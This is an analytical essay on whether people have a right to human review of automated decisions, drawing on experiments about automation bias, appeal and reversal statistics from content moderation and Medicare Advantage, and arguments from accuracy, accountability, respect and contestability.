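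Experts can cope well with a model that is seldom wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of AI-assisted lung pathology in which the displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. The paper counts only 12 observations in which adopting the model's error harmed a pathologist's interpretation.

Harm here means that a diagnosis got worse because the pathologist accepted a wrong prediction. The pathologists did not necessarily correct the other 108 errors, since they may have got some of those cases wrong without the model too.

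### Working together or apart

The dermatology result fits a wider pattern. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 comparisons of people, AI and the two together. Its successor, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), updates itself as new experiments appear. Among experiments that also tested AI alone, it finds that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of people alone or AI alone, by about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

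This benchmark is demanding. The dermatologists improved a great deal with the model but would still fail it, because the model alone did better. Medical trials with language models have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion, but did not clearly beat the AI alone.

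Older research had already cast doubt on human oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 study in which flight crews cross-checked less when they had an automated aid. It also describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, in which an algorithmic risk score did not make people's pretrial decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened racial disparities.

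In 2022 Ben Green, one of the two researchers behind that experiment, surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are largely unable to perform this oversight, and that including them can make a flawed algorithm look safer than it is. The later experiments partly support his first conclusion, since people do catch errors, but too few to justify relying on them as the main safeguard.

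### Why errors get through

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that *automation bias* leads to two kinds of mistake. People follow wrong advice, as when an officer refuses a good applicant because of a low score. They also miss problems because the system did not flag them, as when an officer sees no warning from the software and so never checks the employment dates.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A bank should therefore expect fewer overrides if its officers must justify each one in writing but can confirm a refusal with one click.

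People also reject good AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. Both groups discounted correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Automation bias and distrust can therefore coexist, and efforts to reduce one may worsen the other.

Rare errors make the balance harder to strike. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs and 2% are wrong. An overseer who catches 60% of the wrong ones, but also overturns 5% of the right ones, corrects 120 errors and creates 490. If 20% of the outputs were wrong, the same overseer would correct 1,200 and create 400. The break-even point is an error rate of about 8%. As systems improve, overseers have to become more selective or they will do more harm than good. (This treats all errors as equally bad. An officer who wrongly overturns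 a refusal costs the bank money, but the applicant gets her loan.)

Reviewers also pay less attention after a long run of correct outputs. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one participant described checking the AI's work at first and then deciding to "let it do it". Fatigue probably adds to this. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites research showing that people skip independent checks more often when they are under mental strain. But these experiments last about an hour, so they provide little evidence about how well an officer checks files after reviewing hundreds in a day.

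Finally, an overseer may have no information that the model lacks. In 44 of the dermatology cases, the doctor's first answer and the model's answer were both wrong, and no doctor's final answer was right. The professionals in Italy and Germany worked from the same facts as the model. They thought their strength was judging an applicant's particular situation, but the experiment gave them little chance to do that.

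### How often reviewers reverse decisions

A person who disputes a decision can supply a fact that neither the model nor the overseer had. A reviewer who reads a letter about parental leave knows where to look, much as the programmers knew from the failed check that something was wrong. Reviewing should therefore be easier than overseeing, though the experiments did not test this directly.

*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own procedures under the Act, and that the platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. These figures cover decisions by people as well as by software.

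Users can also take a dispute to an independent settlement body, such as Appeals Centre Europe. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. Where the centre could examine the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. It disagreed in 63% of cases about content that platforms had left up, 52% of cases about content they had removed, and 35% of cases about suspended accounts.

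The centre examined the content in only 28% of its decisions. In the other 72%, the platform did not supply the content, so the centre decided for the user by default. Counting these unexamined cases as reversals would raise the reversal rate from 59% to 88%.

The same problem affects a widely quoted figure from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, and in 72.1% of cases with a substantive legal review. Some of these authors work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so both groups have an interest in the system's success.

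A reversal may also change nothing, because these bodies cannot force the platforms to comply. User Rights found that complainants ended up with what they wanted 69% of the time at TikTok and less than 7% of the time at Meta's platforms.

American health insurance provides a longer record. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within the public Medicare programme, often require approval before treatment. AHA's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* summarises an analysis by KFF, a health policy research organisation. The insurers denied 4.1 million requests, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded. These figures do not separate software's decisions from people's either, so they are evidence about appeals in general.

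### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Successful appeals amount to 9.3% of all denials. The insurers' error rate was therefore about 9% if every unchallenged denial was correct, and about 98% if they were all wrong. The appeals alone cannot narrow this range, and their 80.7% success rate cannot be applied to all denials, because people who appeal differ from people who don't. They may have stronger cases, more help from their doctors, or more at stake.

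The share of disputed decisions that reviewers reverse can depend heavily on who complains. At the lender in the earlier example, reviewers reversed only 11% of the disputed refusals, largely because 900 of the 1,100 requests came from people the lender had rightly refused. If just 40 of those 900 people had asked for a review, the rate would have been 50% with the same software and reviewers.

A random sample avoids this problem. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the US health department's Office of Inspector General had reviewers check 250 denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. The report estimates that 13% of such denials met Medicare's coverage rules and so should probably have been approved. In an earlier study of appeals from 2014 to 2016, insurers overturned about 75%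 of the denials that were appealed.

Even an error rate of 13%, far below 75%, affects many people. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 1.5 million requests in 2018 and overturned 86,193 of those denials on appeal. If 13% of the denials were wrong, appeals corrected fewer than half of the roughly 195,000 errors.

Some reversals do not correct an error. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) points out that the first request may have lacked a document that the appeal then supplied. Insurers may also reverse a denial for tactical reasons. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's quality rating.

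These explanations are hard to tell apart in recent Medicare Advantage data. In June 2024, 19 insurers overturned 95% of appealed denials of admission to skilled nursing facilities, according to HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. Only 18% of the denials were appealed. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports that only 36% of appeals succeeded for long-term care hospitals. Both kinds of denial are subject to the same independent review, so insurers' fear of it cannot be the whole explanation. But a long-term care hospital stay costs Medicare about $43,000 on average, compared with $16,000 for a nursing facility stay, so insurers have more reason to contest appeals over hospital stays.

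When reviewers overturn nearly all the decisions they review, that is a good reason to investigate, as the tribunal rulings against Robodebt were. A low reversal rate is only weak evidence that the original decisions were right, because reviewers may be deferring to them.

### What improves results

**Deciding before seeing the output** reduces over-reliance, according to the research that *Trusting the Tool* summarises. It also leaves a record of the person's initial view. But the dermatologists all answered first, and they still gave up their answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they were right and the model was wrong. The method also takes more work, because the officer has to assess the whole file without help.

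Spending more time on a task is associated with better results. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the fault after they found it, so the gap overstates the benefit of slowing down. On-screen activity was a poor guide to performance, because people who found faults spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading. A bank that counts clicks to check whether its officers are working could therefore penalise the careful ones.

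Some of the most promising evidence is for **feedback**. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the data behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that human–AI combinations appeared to perform better where people learned the outcomes of their decisions and received explanations from the AI. This compares different studies, so other differences between them could explain the result. The programmers' improvement after seeing their results also suggests that feedback helps, but all of them saw their results, and practice may explain part of the gain. Lenders can give this feedback only on the loans they grant.

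Explanations reduce over-reliance on AI when checking its answer is easier than doing the task alone. In other cases they can increase over-reliance, as the misleading sources did in the dermatology study.

**Authority** has the least experimental evidence of the conditions, because participants in these studies can nearly always override the system. The interviews in Italy and Germany suggest that formal power to override is not enough. Professionals were unwilling to challenge their organisation's guidelines and wanted to know when they should override a recommendation. Outside review may help. Medicare Advantage insurers, whose rejected appeals automatically go to an independent reviewer, overturned 67% of appealed denials in 2025. In two other markets, where outside review is not automatic, insurers overturned 47% and 43%. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside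 review makes insurers look more carefully, though the markets also differ in other ways.

Seeded test cases, which are errors planted to see whether overseers notice them, work well as a measurement, but it is less certain that they also keep people alert. In the programming experiment, which depended on seeded errors, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second group had just six people, so the exact figures mean little, but they suggest that the effect of a warning may fade quickly. An occasional exercise, such as the forced errors that AESIA recommends for test environments, may therefore measure how well a bank's officers catch errors without improving their performance.

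### Whether bad results only show bad design

Defenders of oversight reply that most of these experiments put people in conditions where they were bound to fail. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a search for signals and asks whether overseers have the right information and can detect the relevant cues. A poor interface, too little time or a lack of training can each prevent this. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that researchers have neglected how the overseer's job is organised. On this view, the experiments are evidence against careless oversight, and giving up on oversight altogether would be a mistake.

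Human oversight can work, and skill and feedback appear to improve it. The better programmers caught more faults, and the whole group improved with feedback. In the hiring experiment, people who took a test of unconscious associations beforehand were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job. The model rarely misled the pathologists, who were specialists working on their own kind of case.

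But the improvements were limited. After feedback, participants still missed almost half the hidden faults, even though the programs were short, the requirements were written down and a researcher was watching. The dermatologists had relevant expertise, sources to check and a first answer of their own, but still avoided only a third of the model's errors. Better design would probably help them too, but none of these studies comes close to showing that it would let a loan officer catch most wrong scores at a bank's normal working speed.

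The reply also cannot be refuted if every bad result counts as proof of bad design. Defenders could avoid this by stating in advance what a good design is and how many errors it should catch. Green argued similarly in 2022 that agencies should have to show that their form of oversight works before they rely on it.

A bank could test its own arrangements without planting errors. Each year, experienced officers could re-decide 250 randomly chosen refusals, most of them from people who never complained, without seeing the score or the first decision. At ten minutes a file, this would take about 42 hours. If the officers judged 10% of the refusals to be wrong, the bank would know the error rate to within about four percentage points, as far as the officers' judgement can be trusted. To catch mistakes like the one about parental leave, the officers would also have to phone some applicants.

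## The arguments for a right to a human, and the objections

The experiments on overseers weaken the most common reason for wanting a human, that a person will catch the machine's mistakes. But people also want a human because someone should answer for the decision, because they feel entitled to a hearing, or because they want a way to contest it. Some of these reasons support a right to a person, while others support only a right to a reviewer, possibly software, that can change the result.

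### Accuracy: the fact the model never received

Catherine Taylor, who lived in Arkansas, failed an automated background check and was denied federal housing assistance. The check had flagged her by mistake, which emerged only when one conscientious person looked into it. The American law professor Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, takes her story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. He calls it perhaps the most powerful illustration of the worry behind a right to a human, although he goes on to reject that right. The argument from cases like Taylor's runs as follows:

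1. A model can use only the facts it receives.
2. In some cases, a fact that matters is missing or wrong.
3. A person who hears from the applicant can learn that fact and see why it matters.
4. A human reviewer will therefore correct errors that the model cannot.

However, the error is corrected by information from the applicant, and a second machine could use that information too. The woman who was refused a car loan could upload her employer's letter, and a language model could read it and correct her record. If many applicants report the same missing fact, Huq would improve the model's data so that nobody has to appeal. That works for common circumstances such as parental leave, but less well for an applicant whose former employer lost its records in a fire, because banks won't add a data field for something so rare.

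Huq also objects that human reviewers add errors of their own. He cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk assessment tool made its predictions less accurate overall. His other example is the US federal sentencing guidelines, a simple formula that bound judges until 2005. After the Supreme Court gave judges more discretion, differences between their sentences grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled. The sentencing example is weaker evidence because, as Huq acknowledges, different sentences are not necessarily wrong.

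Solove and Matsumi (2024) reply that human flaws don't by themselves justify using machines. They argue that automated decisions rely too much on what is easy to quantify, which changes the decision itself. A bank can measure whether borrowers repay, but a delivery app has no comparable measure of whether a courier's rudeness to a customer was excusable. Huq partly agrees, and would not use machines for ethical judgments or where there is nothing suitable to predict. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about decisions like the car loan, where predictions can be checked against results.

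### Accountability: someone to answer for the decision

A second argument for a human does not depend on who makes fewer mistakes:

1. Someone must answer for a decision that seriously harms a person.
2. Software cannot answer for anything.
3. A person must therefore take or confirm each such decision.

The conclusion goes too far, because people can answer for a system without confirming every output. Requiring a person to confirm each decision may also put the blame on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish studied well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots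 of an Air France airliner. An Observer column, also titled *Moral crumple zones*, adds the safety driver in Uber's self-driving car.

The bank officer who clears 400 proposed refusals a day is in a similar position. If a newspaper reported that the bank had been turning down women because they had taken parental leave, the bank could point out that an officer had confirmed every refusal. But that officer had 63 seconds per file and no say in how the software treated employment gaps. A badly designed right to a human would give banks a legal reason to create more jobs like this.

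The objection shows that people should answer only for what they control. An officer with enough time and authority can fairly answer for a careless review, while the managers who chose the software and set the caseload should answer for those choices. The law already does some of this by holding the organisation responsible, as the Canadian tribunal did when it made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's mistake. The accountability argument therefore supports having a responsible organisation and a manager with real power over the system, but it does not require a person to read every file.

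### Respect: a hearing from someone who can be moved by reasons

The philosopher John Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, asks what would be lost if AI replaced judges. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI might apply the law more consistently than they do. His argument is roughly this:

1. The main value of the rule of law is that it respects people's capacity to weigh reasons and act on them.
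2. Judges fully respect that capacity only if they give the reasons that actually led to the judgment, answer for it, and reason with the parties as fellow human beings.
3. AI cannot do all of this, because it cannot commit itself to the law after weighing the reasons for and against doing so.
4. Replacing a judge with AI therefore takes something valuable from the parties, even if the judgment is correct.

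To show why decisions need real reasons, he describes a system that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the picture. It could be right nearly every time and still have no good reason for its answers. A legal AI might reach the correct result from statistical patterns and then produce a justification that played no part in the decision. Sometimes a separate system writes the explanation.

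Critics reply that people already answer for an AI judge, because people designed it and chose to use it. Tasioulas accepts this but thinks it is a different kind of responsibility. The designers answer in a general way to everyone the system affects, whereas a human judge takes responsibility for one decision about one person. He thinks this helps explain why people may want their case heard in court even when they expect to lose.

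A harder objection is that many human decisions offer no such hearing. Tasioulas himself cites a study of the US asylum system, which assigned applications to judges at random. One judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Huq adds that having a powerful stranger rapidly judge one's flaws can be humiliating, and that some people may find an impersonal machine more dignified. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that automating government decisions can make people freer and more equal, because they no longer depend on an official's discretion. This matters to anyone who has had to please a hostile benefits officer. But automation can also move the discretion to whoever sets the rules, who may be even harder for the claimant to reach.

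Tasioulas answers that a human hearing at least offers the possibility of being understood, and that people can reasonably hope for that. This hope is worth little if the officer has 63 seconds, so his argument is better read as a reason to give reviewers enough time than as a defence of whatever human process exists.

The argument also applies best to courts, which act in the name of a whole community. Even there, Tasioulas does not propose a general ban and would weigh each use of AI separately. Most legal systems seem more cautious. Stern (2024), an Australian appeal judge, reports in *Commentary on John Tasioulas, The Rule of Algorithm* a strong belief in most jurisdictions that AI should not replace judicial decisions, at least for now. A bank, by contrast, does not pass judgment on behalf of the public, and nobody has a general right to a loan. A loan applicant still has a claim to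 respect, but a clear explanation and a fair chance to reply may satisfy much of it.

### Contestability: the power to challenge

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, start from what the affected person can do about a decision. American proposals for regulating AI had concentrated on audits and impact assessments. Kaminski and Urban want an individual right as well, modelled on due process, the legal tradition of giving people notice and a fair chance to be heard. An argument along their lines runs:

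1. People should be able to challenge decisions that seriously affect them.
2. They can do so effectively only if they know the reasons, can submit evidence, and reach a reviewer who can change the result.
3. Audits of a whole system do not give any individual that opportunity.
4. The law should therefore give people a right to contest AI decisions, in addition to requiring audits.

Kaminski and Urban classify such rights along two axes. A law can set precise rules or open standards, and it can mainly prescribe a procedure or also give people a substantive right to a certain result. For a bank, the four combinations might look like this:

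| | Precise rule | Open standard |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Answer every objection within 30 days | Consider every objection fairly |
| Substantive right | Delete any debt the bank cannot document | Reverse any unreasonable refusal |

None of the four combinations specifies who or what reviews the objection. The US Fair Credit Billing Act, one of the existing laws the paper examines, gives cardholders considerable power without guaranteeing them a human reviewer. A cardholder who disputes a charge can withhold that amount while the card company investigates, which gives the company a good reason to investigate properly, whether it uses an employee or software.

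The argument therefore does not show that a reviewer must be human. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) links contestability to dignity and autonomy whether people or algorithms make the decision. It also reports a distinction between explanations that describe how a system reached a result and those that justify the result, and only the second kind fully supports a challenge. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that an employment gap lowered their score by 50 points. That describes the decision, but to contest the bank's policy, the applicant also needs to know why the bank thinks such a gap matters.

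A defender of human review could reply that software tends to repeat its own mistakes. If the scoring model and the AI reviewer both learned from the bank's old decisions, both may treat parental leave as unemployment. This is a good reason to require an independent reviewer, but an employee who learned from the same old decisions may not be independent either.

### A well-calibrated machine instead

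Huq, writing about government decisions, proposes to replace the right to a human with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". He means that the system should not rely on flawed training data, should meet the usual performance standards, and should respect due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than calibration in statistics, where a credit score is calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the people it gives a 20% risk of default do default.

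He compares individual reviews to "retail" correction and prefers to examine the system as a whole. He argues that one wrong result does not prove that the system wronged anyone, since even criminal courts accept some risk of convicting the innocent. He would therefore ask whether the system that classified Catherine Taylor was flawed and, if so, improve it.

The first of three good replies is that a well-calibrated system still makes mistakes. Under Huq's right, an applicant whom a credit agency has confused with a bankrupt namesake might have no claim, although correcting her file would take ten minutes. Criminal courts may tolerate some risk of error, but they also let people appeal.

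Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that reviews also help to find faulty systems. Huq accepts that individual reviews may be of some use for diagnosing faults, but doubts that they are the best tool for it. The Robodebt case supports both sides, because individual rulings exposed the fault but the government took years to act on it.

The two rights are compatible, and Kaminski and Urban want individual challenges in addition to checks on the system. A government with a small budget may have to choose between more auditors and more reviewers. Huq's argument is most useful for that choice, but it does not justify giving individuals no way to challenge a decision.

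### Who gets to use an appeal

Huq also raises a fairness objection. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he imagines wealthy parents appealing against low grades that their children deserved. If reviewers wrongly raise those grades, the appeals add errors and favour families who were already better off. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for elites' access to human treatment while everyone else deals with machines. One example is content moderation, where a select few get human review.

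Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 100 well-advised applicants and 100 who have little time or knowledge of their rights. If 30 of the first group and 5 of the second ask for a review, and reviewers correct 60% of the wrong refusals they see, review helps 18 people in the first group and 3 in the second. This is unfair, but abolishing reviews would take away the second group's three corrections without helping its other 97 members. It would be better to tell everyone about the right and make it easier to use.

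The objection is stronger when people compete for something scarce. If a reviewer wrongly gives a persuasive applicant the last subsidised flat, another family loses it. Group challenges could help. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, by Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri, proposes several versions of a group right to contest AI systems. Under such a right, a tenants' association could challenge a scoring rule on behalf of everyone the rule harms, including people who would never complain themselves.

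### Whether people find human review fairer

Surveys and experiments show that people often prefer a human, but not always for reasons that support a legal right. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, asked people to judge hypothetical government decisions in policing, school admissions and refugee placement. Participants rated decisions as fairest when they combined machine predictions with a high degree of human involvement, and as least fair when they were fully automated.

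*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports another experiment, with 267 participants, that separated human oversight from the ability to contest a decision. Being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. There was no evidence that human oversight did, though a study of this size can miss a small effect. The result makes sense, since telling an applicant that someone oversees the software doesn't give her a way to challenge a decision.

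*Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) suggests that people prefer human reviewers because humans seem easier to influence. In the paper's online study, the preference was stronger among people with a greater desire for control over their lives. This is a good reason to want a human if the reviewer is influenced by evidence such as a letter from an employer, but a bad one if the reviewer is influenced by charm or a familiar accent.

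These studies measure what people think of a procedure, not whether they accept a refusal. Research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler links being heard by an official with obeying the law afterwards, though Huq notes that later work has challenged this evidence. Even if human review increases acceptance, that would not show that it improves decisions, since a bank might calm applicants with a sympathetic officer who never changes a decision.

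Following public preferences can also produce worse results. In 2018, under community pressure, Flint, Michigan, dropped a machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and returned to human judgment, which had a far lower hit rate. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that people may eventually demand decisions by AI. If they do, a right based only on current preferences may not last.

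### A reviewer that is more accurate than a person

Suppose the lender in the earlier example offers an AI reviewer that reads applicants' letters, asks follow-up questions, gives reasons and can reverse a refusal. Of the 1,100 people who ask for a review, the lender wrongly refused 200. Loan officers would correct 120 of these refusals, and the AI reviewer would correct 160. Neither would approve anyone the lender rightly refused. Requiring an officer instead of the AI would therefore leave 40 more people without a loan they should have had.

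**Accuracy** is now an argument against the human reviewer. It could still justify a second look by a person if officers noticed different errors. Suppose they caught 10 of the 40 errors the AI missed. If all 940 unsuccessful applicants asked for a second look, the reviews would take about 157 hours at ten minutes per file. Ten people would get their loans, provided the officers did not start approving the wrong applicants. Whether that is worthwhile depends on figures like these, so accuracy cannot support a general right to a human.

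The argument for **accountability** still holds, but it does not require a human reviewer. The bank can be responsible for its AI reviewer, as it is for its scoring software, and a manager can have the duty to correct or withdraw the AI reviewer. That would also keep a junior officer from being blamed for a system they do not control.

Respect is the only one of the four arguments that still supports requiring the reviewer to be human. In Schmidt Sciences' interview *Community Perspective*, Tasioulas says that even if AI made better decisions, it would remain an open question whether AI could justify them, answer for them and offer the solidarity of one person judging another. He calls better decisions by AI "a massive 'if'", but the assumption no longer seems far-fetched for a narrow task like checking loan files.

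The 40 people who would lose their loans so that everyone could have a human hearing also deserve respect, and it would be hard to justify that loss to them. The bank could avoid this by publishing both success rates and letting each applicant choose. In a dispute about a car loan, most people would probably choose an 80% chance of correction over a 60% chance. A parent in a custody case might reasonably want a judge, but that choice also affects the other parent and the child, so one person cannot make it alone. The argument from respect is strongest in such cases and in criminal trials, where the decision is also a public judgment on someone's conduct.

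The argument from **contestability** still applies in full, because even an accurate reviewer can be wrong in a particular case. It requires a human only where a challenge goes beyond what the AI reviewer can decide. The figure of 160 corrections depends on how someone has already defined a wrong refusal. If the bank's policy is to count parental leave against applicants, a more accurate reviewer will apply that policy more faithfully. An applicant who thinks the policy itself is unfair needs to reach the people who can change it, or a court that can order them to.
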